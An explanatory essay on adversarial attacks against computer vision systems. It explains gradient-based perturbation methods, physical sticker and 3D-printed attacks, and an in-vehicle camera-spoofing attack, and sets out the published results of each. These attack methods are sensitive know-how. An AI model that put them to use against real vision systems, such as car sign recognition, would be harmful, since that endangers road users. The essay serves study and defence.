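# Adversarial attacks on computer vision: failures of sensing and failures of interpretation

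## How does a camera image become an automated decision?

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images. Driver-assistance systems use it to read road signs, and identity services use it to compare a face with a passport photograph. A camera first records the scene as a grid of numbers. A program, now usually a neural network, then assigns the grid a meaning, such as "stop sign".

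An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation that makes a system report something false. Attacks on simple spam filters date to 2004. According to a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), research on images accelerated in 2013, when two groups independently found an efficient way to calculate misleading inputs. One group, Szegedy and colleagues, showed that small changes to a picture could make a deep neural network misclassify it, and coined the term "adversarial example" for the altered input. Researchers have since misled vision systems with stickers, projected light, sound and electromagnetic interference.

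These attacks may not all have the same cause. A laser that floods a camera with light leaves no usable picture. A few stickers on a stop sign leave a clear picture, in which most people would still recognise the sign, and the error arises when the network classifies it. The remedies therefore differ, since a better network cannot recover a sign that the camera never recorded, and a sharper picture of the stickers would not correct the classification. Telling such cases apart requires knowing how the system turns light into a decision.

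### From light to a finished image

Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) divide the route from a stop sign to an approaching car's reaction into four layers: the physical world, the sensor layer, the data preparation layer and the application layer. They drew up this scheme in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security) to sort 42 papers on the security of car cameras and 35 on their robustness to ordinary disturbances.

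The sign reflects daylight towards the camera. The more light the camera receives from a surface, the higher the number it stores at the matching position in the image. Glare, shadow and weather therefore affect these numbers by changing the light before it reaches the camera's electronics.

The sensor layer begins with one or more lenses, which direct light onto an array of thousands or millions of photosensitive elements. Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Computational Photography*, describe these elements as photodiodes, semiconductor devices that convert photons into electric charge. One photodiode typically corresponds to one pixel. A photodiode cannot distinguish colours, so manufacturers lay a mosaic of colour filters over the array. In the most common mosaic, the Bayer pattern, each two-by-two block of pixels has one red, one blue and two green filters. Where a green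 filter covers part of the red sign, the camera does not measure red directly and must estimate it later from the neighbouring pixels. Some car cameras replace some of the coloured filters with clear ones. Kühr and colleagues found no attack or defence in their sample that dealt with the filter mosaic.

A readout circuit then turns the charges into numbers. In CMOS sensors, a widespread type, it often reads the pixels line by line, a method called rolling shutter, so the top and bottom of the sign are recorded at slightly different moments. A typical phone sensor distinguishes 1,024 levels of brightness per pixel, and a large single-lens reflex camera distinguishes between 4,096 and 16,384. Even the larger range may be too small for a shaded sign in front of a low sun. Car cameras often extend the range, either by using several photosensitive elements per pixel or by merging several pictures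 of the same scene taken with different settings. The result is a raw image.

In the data preparation layer, an image signal processor (ISP), which is a dedicated chip or a piece of software, turns the raw image into a finished colour image. It subtracts the small positive value that a sensor outputs even in complete darkness, fills in the readings of defective photodiodes from their neighbours, and brightens the edges of the frame, where less light arrives. It then estimates the two missing colour values at every pixel (demosaicing) and compensates for the colour of the light (white balance). Finally, it converts the colours, reduces noise, adjusts the tone and often scales the image down. Many of these routines are trade secrets, and two camera makers can tune the same chip to produce visibly different pictures.

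Software later in the pipeline can change the sensor's exposure or gain, so one image can affect how the camera takes the next.

### From the image to an action

The neural network in the application layer receives the finished image as three numbers per pixel. It passes them through a series of layers, each of which combines the results of the previous layer using weights set by training on labelled pictures. The intermediate results, called features, measure patterns in the image, perhaps a straight edge or a patch of red, that serve as evidence for a class.

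*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021) describes the network as a function that takes an image and outputs one score for each class, and the decision as the class with the highest score. If "stop sign" scores 0.90 and "speed limit" scores 0.06, the label is "stop sign", and it would be the same at 0.51 against 0.49. An attacker therefore only needs to raise another class's score above the stop sign's, which can be done without removing the evidence for a stop sign.

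After a model labels an image, a further step interprets the label and acts on it, so that "stop sign" leads the car to stop. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) includes this step in its description of machine learning systems in general. A wrong label does damage at this step by causing the wrong action. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example of a stop sign that a classifier labels as a speed limit. Whether the car actually drives on depends on the rest of the system, which may combine the camera with laser range-finding or other sensors.

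### The sensing stage and the interpretation stage

Two short equations are enough to hold the chain together:

x = S(scene)

y = f(x)

The sensing stage, S, consists of the lens, sensor, readout and ISP, which turn light from the scene into the finished image x. The interpretation stage, f, is everything that turns x into the label y. Of the four layers, the physical world supplies the scene, the sensor and data preparation layers make up S, and the application layer contains f and the software that acts on y.

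Sensing fails when x misrepresents the scene beyond the camera's normal error. Every image contains some error. Light arrives in discrete photons, which causes random variation even in a flawless sensor, and heat in the electronics adds more. Very bright and very dark areas fall outside the measurable range. Demosaicing estimates two of every three colour values, and *FreqAdapt*, a 2026 paper on object detection, notes that the successive steps of a traditional ISP can accumulate errors and lose information. A grainy picture of a stop sign at dusk therefore shows normal error, while a picture in which a coloured stripe has replaced the sign is a sensing failure. No single threshold separates normal error from failure for all cameras, since a small phone sensor is normally much noisier than a large one.

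Interpretation fails when the recorded image x still supports the right answer but the network f gives a wrong one. Establishing this requires a reference observer, a person or an independent model that examines x itself rather than the real sign. If the camera recorded only white glare, a network that reports no sign has classified x correctly, even though the system as a whole is wrong about the junction.

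Every layer of the network belongs to the interpretation stage as defined here, from the early layers that respond to simple patterns to the late layers that respond to whole objects. The difference between early and late layers is therefore a difference within f, not between sensing and interpretation.

### Why the line runs behind the ISP

The hardware does not determine this boundary. Kühr and colleagues call their layers conceptual and note that data preparation and application software can run on the same device. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides a similar system into perception, data processing and motion estimation.

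Some designs do away with most of the ISP. Buckler, Jayasuriya and Sampson (2017), in *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision*, switched the ISP's steps on and off for eight vision programs and found that only demosaicing and gamma compression, a form of tone adjustment, mattered to nearly all of them. The error of a 44-layer image classifier rose from 6.3% with the full ISP to 7.2% with just these two steps. They proposed a camera mode that disables the ISP and has the sensor approximate both steps. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception*, instead built an ISP out of small trainable modules and optimised them together with the vision network, which makes the ISP hard to distinguish from a first set of network layers.

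An attack's success can also depend on the image signal processor (ISP). Phan and colleagues calculated changes to raw images that made a classifier assign a wrong label when the images passed through one particular ISP, with a success rate of 92%. They aimed to leave the output of the same classifier unchanged behind other ISPs.

Drawing the line after the ISP is still practical because a reference observer can judge the image an ordinary ISP produces, but could hardly judge a raw mosaic or the numbers inside a network. *ILLRAW* (2026) describes that image as suitable for human viewing. If a camera has no ISP, or has one that its designers trained together with the network, an investigator has to state which set of numbers counts as x before blaming either stage.

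### Where the attacker intervenes and what the attack exploits

An attacker can change a model's input directly or through any earlier step. *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) lists physical objects, sensors, the digital representation and preprocessing as possible points of access. The usual division is coarser and separates digital attacks, which change pixel values after the camera has captured the image, from physical attacks, which act on an object, the light or the camera before a finished image exists.

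An attack's entry point is where the attacker acted, which doesn't establish which weakness made the attack succeed. Kühr and colleagues list each attack's entry point separately from the layer in which it takes effect, and the two can differ. Of the 15 attacks they assign to the sensor layer, 14 enter through the physical world, but so do two of the five they assign to the application layer. Two of the four attacks on data preparation enter through the application layer, which comes later in the chain.

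Even the layer where an attack takes effect is not always where the weakness is. The survey classes printed images and stickers as physical-world attacks, although the network produces the wrong label. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware, sorts attacks by weakness instead. It leaves out physical adversarial examples because these "do not exploit sensor vulnerabilities". This criterion is more useful here, since a sticker reflects ordinary light, which a camera is supposed to measure. *SoK* covers out-of-band signals, which are outside the range a sensor is meant to measure or of a different physical kind.

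All four combinations of place and weakness occur:

| Place of intervention | Sensing is the weakness | Interpretation is the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the world (physical attack) | Strong light saturates the sensor and hides the sign | Stickers leave the sign recognisable, but the label is wrong |
| In the image data (digital attack) | A concealed picture appears when the ISP shrinks the image | Tiny pixel changes leave the sign recognisable, but the label is wrong |

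The least familiar case is the concealed picture, in which the attacker arranges the pixels of a large image so that the hidden content becomes visible only after scaling. The network then classifies the scaled image. This is a failure of sensing only if scaling counts as part of the ISP, so the category again depends on where the boundary between sensing and interpretation lies.

Researchers disagree about how realistic digital attacks are. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) argues that an intruder with access to the image stream might as well change the prediction directly, so the problem probably doesn't exist. Modas and colleagues treat such attacks as a matter of ordinary computer security, but consider them useful for testing and improving models. These arguments are largely convincing for a car, but much less so when the attacker supplies the image. NIST describes a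 commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain, among which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The fraudsters had designed the pages themselves, so they needed no access to the detector's internals. They relied on cropping, masking and blurring, without calculating the changes.

### What the attacker wants and knows

In the simplest mathematical form of a digital attack, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, define an untargeted attack as one that achieves f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), meaning any change of label. A targeted attack must achieve f(x + δ) = t, where t is a class the attacker chose in advance, such as "speed limit". Targeted attacks are harder because they must produce one specific wrong label.

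Both forms usually come with a limit on δ. A common one is epsilon, the maximum change per pixel. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, an epsilon of 8 means that no colour value may change by more than 8. The limit helps to keep the attack inconspicuous. Modas and colleagues explain that it also implies that the attack does not considerably change or destroy the information in the signal. The standard definition thus assumes that x still supports the right answer. Blinding a camera would exceed the limit, so research that starts from this definition will almost inevitably find failures of interpretation. The large number of such studies is therefore not evidence that failures of sensing are rare.

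Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the architecture and the training data, and can calculate how a small change to each pixel would shift the scores. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit images and observe the outputs. According to NIST, recent methods that do this typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also build the attack on a substitute model and hope it transfers, meaning it also works against the real one. "Grey-box" usually means partial knowledge, though Guesmi and colleagues use the word for transfer attacks.

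These terms normally refer to f alone. An attacker may know every weight of the network and still know nothing about S, because the ISP is often proprietary. Phan and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the unknown ISP and used the imitation to calculate their attack.

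## Do digital attacks involve the camera at all?

Most digital attacks do not need to simulate the ISP, because the attacker starts from an image that a camera has already processed. In the laboratory, researchers usually take images from a public collection, change the pixel values and feed the result to a network. They often use MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) or ImageNet (photographs, usually in 1,000 classes).

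Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, worked this way when they discovered the effect. They looked for the smallest change r that would make a network f give an image x a wrong label l of their choice:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the condition on x + r keeps the result a valid image. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. For every network and image they tried, they found a misclassified version that was hard to distinguish from the original. In 64 photographs altered to mislead the classifier AlexNet, the average change was 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

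### From one step to many

This search was expensive. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single formula, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label y a low score, and θ is the network's weights. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry for each colour value in the image, which gives how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Every colour value therefore moves up or down by the same amount, epsilon (ε), in whichever direction makes the correct label less likely.

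Computing the gradient takes one pass of backpropagation, the procedure also used to train networks. Training uses the gradient to adjust the network's weights, but the attacker leaves the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead.

On MNIST, with an ε of 0.25, the method raised the error rate of a simple classifier without hidden layers to 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 would be obvious in a photograph, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits easily. Much smaller changes can work on photographs. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a picture that the network VGG-19 labelled "robin" with 98.23% confidence. A gradient-sign change of at most 4/255 per value made the network label it differently.

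A single step relies on the slope at the original image, which may no longer be right a few brightness levels away. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore favoured projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps and recalculates the slope each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The index t counts the steps, α is the size of one step, and L is again the cost function. The projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. Suppose a colour value starts at 100, ε is 8 and α is 2. Five upward steps would take the value to 110, so the projection sets it back to 108. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the permitted range. PGD is the same as the gradient-sign method if it takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

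Taking more steps makes the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to withstand attacks. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. At an ε of 8, one gradient-sign step reduced this to 56.1%, and 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 45.8%. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses for each image were similar, which suggests that the attack doesn't depend on a lucky starting point.

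### Why tiny changes add up

A toy classifier with a single linear score makes the arithmetic visible. It multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the products, so changing the inputs by δ moves the score by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Let every weight have a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and let every input change by 2/255, which is two brightness steps. If the attacker gives each change the same sign as its weight, all the products are positive:

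150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8

If a coin toss decides each sign, most of the products cancel. The typical remainder grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.03

The ratio between the two is √150,528, or about 388. Both images have changed by the same amount at every pixel and differ only in which changes are positive and which are negative.

Suppose the correct class leads by 2 points. With aligned signs, the attacker needs about a third of one brightness step per input. An ordinary image file cannot store a third of a step, but changing one input in three by a full step has the same effect. With random signs, the attacker would typically need around 131 steps per input, half the brightness range, which would destroy most of the picture.

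The ratio is largest when the weights are equal. If they followed a bell curve around zero, the ratio would be about 310 instead of 388, which is not an important difference.

Goodfellow and colleagues generalized this calculation to n inputs with an average weight size of m, where the score can move by ε·m·n. They concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation's assumption that a network is linear in the region around an image. It found that the original and altered images lay in different linear regions, and that there was more non-linearity along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. This rules out the strict version of the explanation, but an approximate version could still hold because a network can pass through many linear pieces whose slopes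 barely differ. The toy example is best taken as an explanation of how small changes can accumulate, and experiments are needed to determine whether real networks show the same gap between aligned and random changes.

### Random noise as a control

Random noise serves as a control here. If the size of the change alone caused the errors, random noise of the same size should cause them too.

Digital attacks do not involve the camera. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared calculated changes to images with random noise. Calculated changes with an average size of 0.065 made an MNIST network with two hidden layers misclassify every digit. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and at 0.3 the error rate was 4.3%. At a standard deviation of 1, the digits were hardly readable, but about half of the labels were still correct.

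The gap between random noise and adversarial changes grows with image size. In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved that random noise must be roughly √d times as long as the smallest adversarial change to alter the classification, where d is the number of inputs, provided the boundary between two classes curves only gently. For ImageNet pictures they estimated the factor at about 400, close to the 388 of the toy example. An earlier analysis of linear classifiers, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), found a factor of at least 15 in an example with 2,500 inputs.

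Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can't make just any change to the image. They picked a small random set of directions and searched for the most damaging combination of them. When the set contained 1% of the available dimensions, theory predicted that the attacker would need a change about ten times as large as the smallest one that would work without this restriction. Measurements on two ImageNet networks came within 4% of this prediction. The smallest change is so small that one ten times as large may still be invisible, so a mostly random attack can still succeed.

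Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared adversarial and random changes image by image. They found a successful adversarial change for 94.2% of ImageNet pictures with the network ResNet50 and for 97.07% with VGG19. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each of these vulnerable pictures, up to ten times as large as the adversarial one. The random changes caused even one wrong label for only 2.5% of these pictures with ResNet50 and 1.4% with VGG19.

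Their theorem explains why random sampling so rarely finds the weakness. If a flat boundary lies at distance a from an image, and someone draws random changes from a ball of radius b around it, then the chance that a single draw crosses the boundary is at most

½ · (1 − a²/b²)^(n/2)

With 150,528 inputs and a ball ten times as wide as the distance, this is less than 10⁻³²⁸. The measured rates of 2.5% and 1.4% are small, as the theorem predicts, but far higher than this figure. Either the boundaries of real networks aren't flat or the attack did not find the shortest way across them, and probably both are true.

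Newer networks show the same pattern unless their developers train them against attacks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a conventionally trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The network kept 97.64% of its correct labels under random noise of up to 0.03 per value and 47.07% under noise four times as strong, but its accuracy fell to 0.0% after 20 steps of PGD. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack, a standard set of test attacks, reduces the accuracy of nearly all models without adversarial training to below 0.1.

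The damage therefore comes far more from the pattern of the change than from its size. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*, Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues (2023) found that noise of the same size also has a smaller effect than an attack inside VGG-16, and that the difference tended to grow in deeper layers. This is a problem for anyone who buys or certifies a vision system, because a network can pass a demanding noise test and still fail on almost every image that an attacker prepares.

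Training on noise does not help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another on digits with uniform noise. Their error rates under attack were 86.2% and 90.4%, against 89.4% for the network trained without noise. Random noise has, on average, no component in the direction of the attack, so the networks had almost nothing to learn from it.

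### Are altered pixels a kind of false sensing?

One objection to blaming the network is that a digital attack is a sensing failure produced with software. The network receives pixel values that no camera measured, and engineers would call such data corrupted.

Random noise corrupts the data as much as a digital attack does but usually leaves the label unchanged, so the difference must come from how f responds to one particular pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an image file with 8 bits per value discards every difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to changes below that limit. In their best-known demonstration, ε corresponded to the smallest bit of such a file. Ordinary sensor noise can also change a pixel by one or two steps of 1/255, so a change of that size is within the normal error of the sensing stage.

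A more direct test is to give the same corrupted images to a different network. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, which misclassified all of them. A similar network with 200 units per layer got only 6.6% of them wrong, so the evidence for the correct digit was evidently still in the images. Another test is to keep the kind of attack and change only the network's weights. With an ε of 0.3, the gradient-sign method cut the accuracy of a conventionally trained MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%. Mądry and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on adversarial examples, recalculated the attack for it and measured 95.6% accuracy, with no improvement in the camera or the image files.

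Switching to a different classifier does not always correct the label. In the 2013 experiments, 87.1% of the adversarial digits made for one linear classifier also fooled another. Networks can share a weakness, perhaps because they rely on the same non-robust features, which are patterns that do predict a class but that a tiny change can reverse. If a person can read the digit, the shared weakness is still one of interpretation.

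The objection holds for large changes. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker allowed to change every pixel value by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no classifier could recover the label from that. Even standard attacks may change images too much for some purposes. *Beyond Accuracy* cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack alters images significantly and makes them easy to detect. Staying within a limit on ε therefore does not guarantee that a reference observer could still give the right answer.

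### What the attacker must be able to do

A digital attacker needs no knowledge of the camera, only a way to change pixel values before they reach the network. Anyone who uploads a picture can do this, but an attacker targeting a car or a passport gate would have to break into the system first.

The attacker also needs a gradient, which the formulas above compute from the target network's weights. Without those weights, the attack has to transfer from a substitute network, which usually makes it less effective. Mądry and colleagues measured this on their attack-resistant CIFAR-10 network. PGD with the network's own gradients left 45.8% of the labels correct. When they calculated the changes on an independently trained copy, using seven steps, 64.2% were correct. With a copy trained only on ordinary images, 86.0% were correct, just below the 87.3% without any attack.

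Time can also limit an attacker, because the gradient depends on the image. A fraudster with a single photograph can spend all night on the calculation, but a car's camera produces a new image many times a second. An attacker could try to prepare one change that works on many images. In a simplified mathematical model, Sutton and colleagues proved that if the number of inputs is large, a change that pushes one image well over the boundary will very probably do the same to another image of the same class. This suggests the approach could work, but it doesn't show that it works on a moving car.

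### Tampering on the cable

An attack on the link between a working camera and the computer is a borderline case. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, attacked such a link in a test car. They assumed that the video had no cryptographic protection and that the intruder had taken over another electronic unit on the car's Ethernet network and could intercept traffic from there.

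The camera sent each image as 263 packets of pixel data, each holding between four and five rows. In the simplest version, the intruder pauses the camera with an ordinary control command, sends a complete fake image and switches the camera back on. A less conspicuous version leaves the camera running. The intruder pastes a stop sign into a strip of the previous image and sends the forged packets slightly ahead of the genuine ones. Less than 10% of the image needs to change. An object detector that stood in for the car's software recognised the inserted signs, but the experiment did not include making the car brake.

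This attack is digital by its entry point, but the detector made no mistake. A person looking at the received image would also report a stop sign, although there was none on the road. The lens and sensor also worked properly. In this car, the camera transmitted the raw mosaic and the computer did the demosaicing, so the forgery took place in the middle of the sensing stage. If the camera had sent finished images, the same forgery would have fallen between S and f. In both designs, x misrepresents the scene. A better classifier would only recognise the forged sign more reliably, so the remedy has to protect the link between the camera and the computer.

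Peri and Wool give a practical reason for an intruder with access to the image stream to alter the images rather than falsify the prediction. Carmakers protect the internal network that carries commands to the brakes and engine better than the one that carries video, and stopping a moving car safely through individual commands is difficult. An intruder who inserts a stop sign leaves the braking to the car's own software. But someone who can insert an entire sign has little use for an invisible perturbation, unless a person or a second program is also checking the images.

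## How do printed and painted attacks survive the camera?

An attacker who cannot access the image data can alter the object in front of the camera with paint, stickers or a printed poster. The camera still works normally. The attacker chooses the colours on the object's surface but cannot control individual pixels, because their values also depend on the distance, the light, the lens and the camera's image signal processor.

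### What happens to a fine pattern

Suppose someone prints a fine checkerboard on a sign, whose squares alternate between 8 brightness steps lighter and 8 steps darker than the background. At a distance where each pixel covers exactly one square, the camera records the differences. At twice the distance, each pixel covers four squares, two light and two dark, and the differences cancel. A slanted view squeezes the pattern in one direction, blur mixes neighbouring pixels, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. Printing also changes the colours before the photo is taken, because a printer can reproduce only some colours, and those only approximately.

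Such losses are serious for small digital perturbations, which work through their pattern rather than their size. Once the camera has scrambled the pattern, what is left does little more harm than random noise. In *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) conclude that the camera in effect filters out small perturbations, which is why most physical attacks use visible changes.

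### Photographs of printed images

Adversarial images can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They altered ImageNet pictures to mislead the classifier Inception v3, whose weights they knew, without adjusting the attack for the printer or camera. They printed the altered pictures next to the originals on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone, held roughly straight above the page in normal indoor light. A program used codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photograph and cut out the individual pictures.

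They compared three methods. The "fast" method is the single gradient-sign step. The "basic iterative" method is PGD in steps of one brightness level, starting from the unaltered picture. The "least likely class" method also takes small steps, but towards the label that the classifier considered least probable for the original picture, so that a dog might become an aeroplane. With an ε of 16 and 102 randomly chosen pictures per method, the classifier gave these shares of correct labels:

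| Method | Altered file | Photo of altered print | Photo of unaltered print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The least likely class method was the most effective on digital images but the least effective on photographed prints. The fast method lost almost none of its effectiveness, and the classifier mislabelled nearly two thirds of its photographed prints. But the classifier also mislabelled a fifth of the unaltered prints, so the attack accounts for about 43 percentage points of that error rate. The least likely class method added only 11 points, and almost none with an ε of 4.

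Kurakin and colleagues also calculated a "destruction rate", the share of successful digital attacks that printing and photography undid. With an ε of 16, it was 12.5% for the fast method, 40.4% for the basic iterative method and 72.2% for the least likely class method. When they used only pictures that the classifier had mislabelled with at least 80% confidence before printing, the rate fell to 5.1% for the fast method but rose to 60.0% for the basic iterative method, although they had expected these pictures to survive better. Their explanation is that the iterative methods often reach high confidence through subtle combinations of pixel values that do not survive a photograph. High confidence before printing is therefore not a reliable guide to which attacks will work afterwards.

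Further tests on the computer examined the possible causes separately. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80–90% for the iterative methods. This fits the checkerboard example, since the pattern survives brightening but not blurring.

### The objection from moving cars

A phone held above a sheet of paper is an easy case for an attack, but a car photographs a sign from constantly changing distances and angles as it approaches. Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that this movement would make the attacks largely harmless. They tested YOLO, an object detector, which has to find the objects in a scene as well as label them, whereas a classifier gives the whole picture one label.

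In one study, researchers altered pictures of stop signs with large perturbations, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered with an iterative method. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect. The researchers also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one run YOLO reported a sports ball in two frames, but otherwise it treated altered and unaltered prints similarly. A car could ignore such isolated errors by taking a majority vote over successive frames.

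Contrary to the general claim, one attack in the same experiment became stronger with distance. When signs were altered with the gradient-sign method to mislead a traffic-sign classifier, the recognition rate was 70% of the normal rate at 0.5 metres but only 23% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the pattern, which was coarser and therefore easier to see from further away. An attacker may therefore be able to find coarse patterns that still work at distances where fine ones are lost.

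### One pattern for many views

OpenAI published a reply, *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), within about a week. It confirmed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. Enlarging an altered picture of a cat by 0.2% changed the classifier's label from "desktop computer" back to "tabby cat". Athalye then included random changes of scale when calculating the alteration, and the resulting picture misled the classifier at every scale tested.

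Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned this idea into a general method, expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for the altered image or surface x′ that solves

maximise E₍t∼T₎ [ log P(c | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here t is one random change of view, such as a rotation with dimmer light, T is the range of views the attacker expects, and E is the average over those views. P(c | t(x′)) is the probability the network assigns to the attacker's chosen class c in view t. The second term penalises visible differences d from the original, with weight λ. At each step, a program draws a sample of views, computes the gradient for each and changes x′ in the direction that helps most on average.

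Averaging the logarithm favours patterns that work reasonably well in every view. Suppose one pattern gives the target class a probability of 0.99 in one view and 0.01 in nine others, while a second gives it 0.6 in all ten. The average logarithm is about −4.1 for the first and −0.5 for the second, so the method selects the second, even though the first does better in one view.

Athalye and colleagues applied the method to three-dimensional objects by treating each simulated picture of an object as a transformation of its surface colours. The simulation covered every rotation, lighting from half to double the normal brightness, camera noise and errors in the printed colours. They printed a turtle and a baseball on a commercial 3D printer and photographed each 100 times while walking around it. Inception v3 labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16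 and labelled it correctly in two. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31 and labelled it correctly in ten. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

The method isn't guaranteed to work for views outside the simulated range, and widening that range generally requires a more visible change. In simulation, flat pictures produced the target label in 96.4% of views on average, and three-dimensional objects in 83.4%. The objects needed about a hundred times as much change per pixel on average.

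### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, doubted that simulation alone could capture every physical effect, so they combined simulated changes with real photographs of a stop sign taken from different distances and angles. They confined the attack to the sign because an attacker can put stickers there but can't alter the background. They found the parts of the sign where small changes had the greatest effect, then restricted the pattern to a few areas shaped like graffiti.

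Another term in the calculation penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplied together the distances to all printable colours. If the colour was printable, one of these distances was zero, which made the penalty zero.

The main test in "Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" used a real stop sign with black and white rectangles stuck on it. The sign was photographed from 15 positions, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres, and a classifier trained for the study on 17 types of American road sign labelled it "Speed Limit 45" every time. In a second test, a phone filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of sampled frames. Stickers designed for a second classifier succeeded in 80% of positions and 87.5% of sampled frames. Both classifiers had been accurate on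 ordinary test images (91% and 95.7%), and the first recognised the sign in every frame when it had no stickers.

The first classifier's scores are more informative than its labels. It ranked "stop" second in 13 of the 15 positions, and in one photograph it gave "Speed Limit 45" a score of 0.39 and "stop" 0.30. Evidence for a stop sign had clearly passed through the camera and influenced the network.

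The experiment was easier than real driving in one respect, because the investigators cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the frame. With less careful, partly random crops, the sticker attack produced the intended label in 70% of cases for the first classifier and 60% for the second, and a wrong label of some kind in 90% and 100%. Shepherd, in *Three Paper Thursday*, also criticised the team for altering both training sets without explaining the specific changes. That criticism is only partly fair, because the paper reports keeping the 17 most common American signs and replacing German stop signs with American ones, though these details would not be enough to rebuild the training sets exactly.

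### Do the stickers fool a detector?

The dispute came to centre on the hand-made crops. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the original pictures and videos, which Eykholt's team had given them. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

"Standard Detectors Aren't (Currently) Fooled by Physical Adversarial Stop Signs" argues that cropping a sign closely and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effects of distance and angle. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign and rarely draws it precisely, so the position of the sticker pattern within the box keeps changing slightly. The paper also argues that an attack on a classifier of neatly cropped signs is of no particular interest, because no application needs such a classifier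 by itself.

This was a fair criticism of the claimed threat to cars, but the stickers had been optimised for different networks. Their failure against YOLO showed that they did not transfer, and left open whether stickers designed for YOLO would work. Lu, Sibai and Fabry soon answered part of that question themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). Their patterns misled both detectors, including on physical objects, but required large perturbations.

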